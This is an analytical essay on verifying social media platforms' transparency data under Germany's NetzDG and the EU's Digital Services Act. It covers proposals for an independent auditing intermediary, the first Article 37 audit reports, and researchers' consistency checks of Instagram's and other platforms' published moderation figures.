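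The participants thought the DSA gave users new power but also new work. People who report illegal content need legal knowledge and have to take part in a legal process, possibly while upset by what they have just seen. Even the experts found the platforms' moderation opaque. The researchers recommended better feedback to people who report content, more information about the process and closer cooperation between the organisations involved.

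The law itself creates some of this burden. Article 16 requires platforms to let users submit a reasoned explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, a statement of good faith, and, except when reporting child sexual abuse offences, their name and email address. A sufficiently precise notice can establish that the platform knew about illegal content, and the platform may then be liable if it does not act. Meta's new categories will spare users the legal explanation, but a moderator who only learns that someone selected "fraud" will have less information to judge the report.

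Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed experts rather than ordinary users, choosing them for their legal knowledge and their experience with people who report content. The study is therefore good evidence of where the reporting process requires legal knowledge, but it cannot show how many people give up, at which screen, or whether they send a standard flag instead. Platforms could learn much of this from their own usage logs.

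## Who should check the figures platforms publish

Readers of the NetzDG reports for the first half of 2018 could not meaningfully compare Facebook's 886 legal complaints with Twitter's total, or check the number against Facebook's records. Standardising the data settles what every company has to count, while verifying it means that someone independent compares the published figures with the company's records. Standardised figures can still be wrong, and an auditor can confirm a figure that is of little use to readers if the company could choose what to count.

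### Why Wagner turned to audits

Wagner and several co-authors argued for independent checks. *Establishing Auditing Intermediaries to Verify Platform Data* (Wagner and Kuklis, 2021) describes how an "auditing intermediary" would check platform data and pass verified results to regulators. Wagner and Lubos Kuklis, then head of the Slovak media authority, presented the same idea in a blog post for the London School of Economics. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) cites *Auditing Big Tech*, a 2021 report by Wagner and others, on the need to keep such a body independent and outside the regulators. Wagner, Martin Husovec, Kuklis and Eliška Pírková applied the idea to the draft DSA in *The next step towards auditing intermediaries* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog.

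In their 2021 chapter, Wagner and Kuklis started from the position of a media regulator or election board that wants to know what content people are sharing in its country. Such a body has to rely on data from companies that are usually based elsewhere, and it cannot check that data. The companies also choose the categories, which lets them shape the policy debate. Wagner and Kuklis argued that the NetzDG showed a legal duty to publish does not solve this problem, since Facebook was still fined over its mandatory report. They blamed the law for not setting a standard format, and the platforms for not agreeing on one themselves.

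The Facebook case supports only part of this argument. The BfJ found fault with the report without an auditor, and the dispute was about which complaints Facebook should have counted. An auditor who accepted Facebook's definition and checked the submitted forms would probably have confirmed the figure of 886. The 2022 post gives a better example of why verification matters, which is that large platforms had given incorrect data to researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing project. An auditor with access to a platform's records could catch such errors.

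### How an auditing intermediary would work

A regulator would ask the intermediary a specific policy question, or ask it to check a regular transparency report. The intermediary would examine the relevant data, the platform's infrastructure and policies, and how the platform compiles its figures. It would also carry out spot checks and try to reproduce the figures. It would give the verified data only to authorities with the legal power to use them, for a purpose and to an extent that the law specifies. Those authorities would decide whether to act.

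Under the NetzDG, for example, the BfJ could have asked how many standard flags in Germany concerned potentially criminal posts, a number Facebook did not publish. The intermediary could have drawn a sample of flags, had lawyers assess the posts and given the BfJ an estimate without handing over the posts.

Wagner and Kuklis give six reasons for leaving this work to a separate body instead of letting every regulator do its own audits:

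- **Privacy:** fewer people would see sensitive data, and regulators and the public would receive only a limited, verified part of it.
- **Limits on regulators:** an authority that has to go through an intermediary cannot easily use platform data for purposes outside its mandate.
- **Security:** every additional point of access to a platform's systems is a risk, so there should be few of them.
- **Less duplication:** platforms would not have to answer similar questions again and again, and could not give different regulators conflicting answers.
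- **Help for weaker regulators:** authorities without the money or skills for an audit could still get verified data.
- **Protection against capture:** auditors should not be able to check Facebook and then take a job at Google, even several years later. Such a strict rule makes recruitment difficult, so it is more practical for a small group of auditors than for whole regulators.

The arguments about duplication and weaker regulators are the most convincing. Centralisation has mixed effects on privacy and security, because a single body holding data from several platforms would be an attractive target, and its mistakes would affect every regulator that relied on it.

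In the 2022 post, the intermediary would also serve researchers, journalists and the public, and help smaller companies produce reliable reports at a reasonable cost. It could tailor data to each recipient, for instance through differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to make it hard to identify individuals.

### Who could be independent enough

The chapter allows for a public or a private intermediary but develops only the public version. Citing the 2020 paper, Wagner and Kuklis rule out an agency like the BfJ because it belongs to Germany's justice ministry and must follow instructions from a politically appointed minister. A government that can instruct the auditor could influence which platforms the auditor examines and when, which would be particularly worrying around an election. Wagner and Kuklis do not claim that a minister interfered in the Facebook case.

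Wagner and Kuklis also considered existing independent authorities. Media regulators vary in their independence and usually lack auditing skills, while data protection authorities have the technical skills but too few staff for the work they already do. Wagner and Kuklis therefore preferred a new European institution that would draw on expertise from bodies such as the European Court of Auditors.

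The 2022 post raised a similar objection to the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms but is also the EU's executive. It identified the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, as the closest match among existing bodies because the centre's staff already analyse large datasets and study companies. Since the centre is part of the Commission, the post called for clear rules separating it from the enforcers.

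A new agency could also face political pressure. Wagner and Kuklis expect auditing intermediaries to become the focus of power struggles, and call for guaranteed independence and careful staff selection. They say little about how to secure either, a serious gap in a proposal that depends heavily on trust in one institution.

### How much an auditor needs to see

To answer the worry that an auditor would read everyone's posts, Wagner and Kuklis compare their proposal with audits of banks' compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. US banks must monitor certain types of transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency. Auditors look at a bank's procedures for finding and reporting these transactions, not at every transaction. A platform auditor would likewise mainly examine how the company produces its figures. Wagner and Kuklis conclude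 that audits need not include anyone's personal data.

That goes too far if the audit is also meant to show whether moderators classified posts correctly. When Wagner and others later studied German moderation records, they had to read the posts to find that moderators had mostly given legal reasons for deleting lawful ones. Spot checks would therefore sometimes have to include posts, which often contain personal data. The comparison with banks is a good argument against unlimited access, but auditors would still need some access to individual cases.

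The last difficulty Wagner and Kuklis raise in the chapter is the lack of common reporting standards. Each company had built its systems around its own categories, so even honest companies could not easily supply comparable data. They point to aviation, where three international organisations had developed a standard format for sending passenger data to governments. The EU has since introduced harmonised templates for DSA transparency reports, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The first reports to use them cover the second half of that year.

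### The audits the EU chose

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, but the DSA did not create a public auditing intermediary.

| | Auditing intermediary | Article 37 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Regulators turn to a permanent public body | The platform hires a firm |
| Who pays | Not specified in the 2021 chapter | The platform |
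| What is audited | Data behind transparency reports or a regulator's question | Compliance with the DSA's due diligence duties and voluntary commitments |
| What comes out | Verified data | A verdict on each duty and an overall opinion |
| Who sees it | Authorities with a legal right to the data; in the 2022 version also researchers and the public | The Commission; the public sees a version without confidential parts |

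An audit by the intermediary would give a regulator a checked figure for how many people reported criminal content, while an Article 37 audit would tell it whether the platform had met its reporting duty. That duty includes accuracy, since auditors have to assess whether transparency reports are free from material errors and omissions. But Zornetta points out that the EU's audit rules do not define a material error, so each auditor has to decide what counts as one.

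Platforms pay for their own DSA audits, just as companies pay for the audits of their accounts. The DSA prohibits fees that depend on the result, and excludes firms that have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. But financial auditors apply standards developed over decades, while DSA auditors had no such standards in the first round and often worked with definitions supplied by the platform. The platform therefore had a say in both who audited it and the criteria they used.

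### What the first auditors found

Zornetta examined the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024. Ernst & Young carried out about half of the audits, including those of Meta's and Google's services. Wikipedia was the only service to meet every duty that applied to it. Auditors found Facebook and Instagram only partly compliant with the basic transparency reporting duty, because the platforms' reports left out restrictions on users' ability to earn money and didn't break down moderation decisions on business content.

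Some auditors did more than read documents. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own counting method to its internal data, got numbers that differed from the published ones, and concluded that the report was incorrect. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented list of the steps and systems behind its report. Both auditors were private firms paid by the platforms, and they found the sort of problems Wagner and Kuklis wanted an auditor to find.

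The audit of X was less reassuring. The auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised several parts of X's transparency report but found X fully compliant with its duty to submit moderation decisions to the DSA Transparency Database. In this public database, run by the Commission, platforms record a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content or accounts. X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, yet according to Zornetta the database contained no X decisions marked as automated. The auditor seems to have checked whether X submitted statements, but not whether those statements matched its report.

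Auditors systematically compared the two sources in only a few of the 19 audits. They mostly tested samples of individual disclosures and gave less attention to the systems that produced them. The comparison with money-laundering audits suggests giving those systems more weight, since an auditor who finds one correct number cannot assume that the next report will be correct.

### Audits of recommender algorithms

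Article 37 audits also cover recommender systems, the algorithms that select which posts users see. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors assessed these systems and compliance with the rules on targeted advertising at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms must let users change their recommendation settings, and the auditors tested this in different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change of settings. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram, which were almost identical, described checking that the option existed and was easy to reach.

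TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it lacked the evidence to determine whether the settings had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed their audits on claims backed by little published evidence. If that pattern continues, platforms will have a reason to prefer auditors who are less open about what they could not test.

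The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found similar variation across a slightly different group of platforms. Facebook supplied its own definition of "directly and easily accessible", and Snap defined "easily accessible" simply as available to all users. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable.

Checking procedures also works less well for recommender systems than for complaint counts. A documented counting method will usually give the same result next month, but a recommender system keeps changing as it learns from new data. Platforms' explanations can mislead auditors too. In earlier research cited by Solarova and colleagues, some test accounts never commented on anything, yet TikTok told them that it had recommended 34% of their videos because they had commented on similar ones. Solarova and colleagues propose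 that auditors simulate users and observe what the algorithm shows them. This would test how the system behaves, but the results could depend on how the auditors set up the accounts and how long they ran them.

Their analysis covers only the public versions of four audit reports. The confidential annexes may contain stronger tests, but outside researchers cannot use them to judge the quality of the audits.

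### Checking Instagram's figures from outside

Researchers without access to a platform's records can still test whether its published figures are consistent. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the numbers within each of Instagram's first four DSA transparency reports added up (internal consistency), whether they matched other disclosures such as the Transparency Database (external consistency), and whether they were comparable over time (historical consistency).

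For the internal check, they added up the content removals Instagram listed by type of violation and compared the sum with Instagram's stated total.

| Instagram's report | Stated total of removals | Gap between listed categories and total | Gap as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76,298,413 | 71,400,270 | 93.6% |
| Second | 37,039,411 | 1,370,980 | 3.7% |
| Third | 12,136,947 | 1,253,173 | 10.3% |
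| Fourth | 6,760,857 | 147,746 | 2.2% |

The gap for the fourth report comes from the study's text. The categories in the study's table leave a smaller gap of 92,702, and the study does not explain the difference.

Instagram labelled the total as including "other violations", so the listed categories were not meant to add up to it. Spam probably explains much of the gap between the categories and the total in the first report, which had no separate line for spam. The second report listed 29.6 million spam removals. Without that line, its gap would have been about 31 million, or 84% of the total.

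The gap in the first report is still a problem because readers could not tell what more than nine in ten removals were for. Unlisted violations, double counting and mistakes would all look the same to an outsider. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the EU's harmonised reporting rules require totals to equal the sum of their categories. Those rules were not yet mandatory for the four reports, so the gaps do not show that Instagram broke them.

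The external check compared the number of accounts Instagram said it had terminated with the number in the database. The third report gave about 18.0 million terminations and the database 12.6 million. For the fourth report, the database figure was higher, at 23.7 million compared with 18.5 million in the report. If Instagram had only failed to submit some decisions to the database, the report should have been higher both times. Differences in timing or definitions could explain the reversal, especially as Instagram used "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in the database.

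The historical check showed that total removals fell by 51%, 67% and 44% from one report to the next, and Instagram did not explain why. The totals can be misleading here too, because removals in the listed categories other than spam rose by 23% between the first and second reports, from 4.9 million to 6.0 million, while the total halved. In the third report, removals for child nudity and physical abuse increased almost sixfold, and the share that were automated fell from 35% to 4%. These changes could reflect a new policy, a change in how Instagram classified posts or more human review, but Instagram did not say which.

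These checks take little effort, and anyone can repeat them. Auditors can use them to decide where to look, but the checks will miss a mistake that a platform makes in every disclosure, because the figures will still be consistent.

### Harmonised reports that still disagree

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the EU's common templates. It compares the reports of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million decisions they submitted to the Transparency Database for the same period. All eight platforms had problems with the quality or consistency of their data.

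Meta's figures matched fairly well. Instagram reported 55.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its platform rules, and the database contained 53.1 million. YouTube reported 30.0 million such actions against user content but had submitted only about 170,000 to the database. X reported 20.9 million and had submitted none. Snapchat's transparency report listed 2,961 actions following users' reports of illegal content, while the database contained almost 1.8 million.

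The templates also left some definitions open. When content broke both the law and their own rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest recorded only the rule violation. X stated that it took no own-initiative action on grounds of illegality. Only Snapchat systematically marked rule violations that were also illegal. So although all the platforms now use the same form, readers have much the same difficulty working out how much illegal content a platform removes as they had with the NetzDG reports.

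Some of the mistakes Trujillo and colleagues found were simple. YouTube's figures implied 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, and several platforms gave the accuracy of their automated moderation by country when the template asked for it by language. Software could reject wrongly formatted files before publication, as the researchers recommend. They could not tell from the published data why the larger discrepancies arose, which of the two sources was more accurate, or whether a platform had left decisions out of both. An auditor would need access to the platform's internal records to answer those questions.
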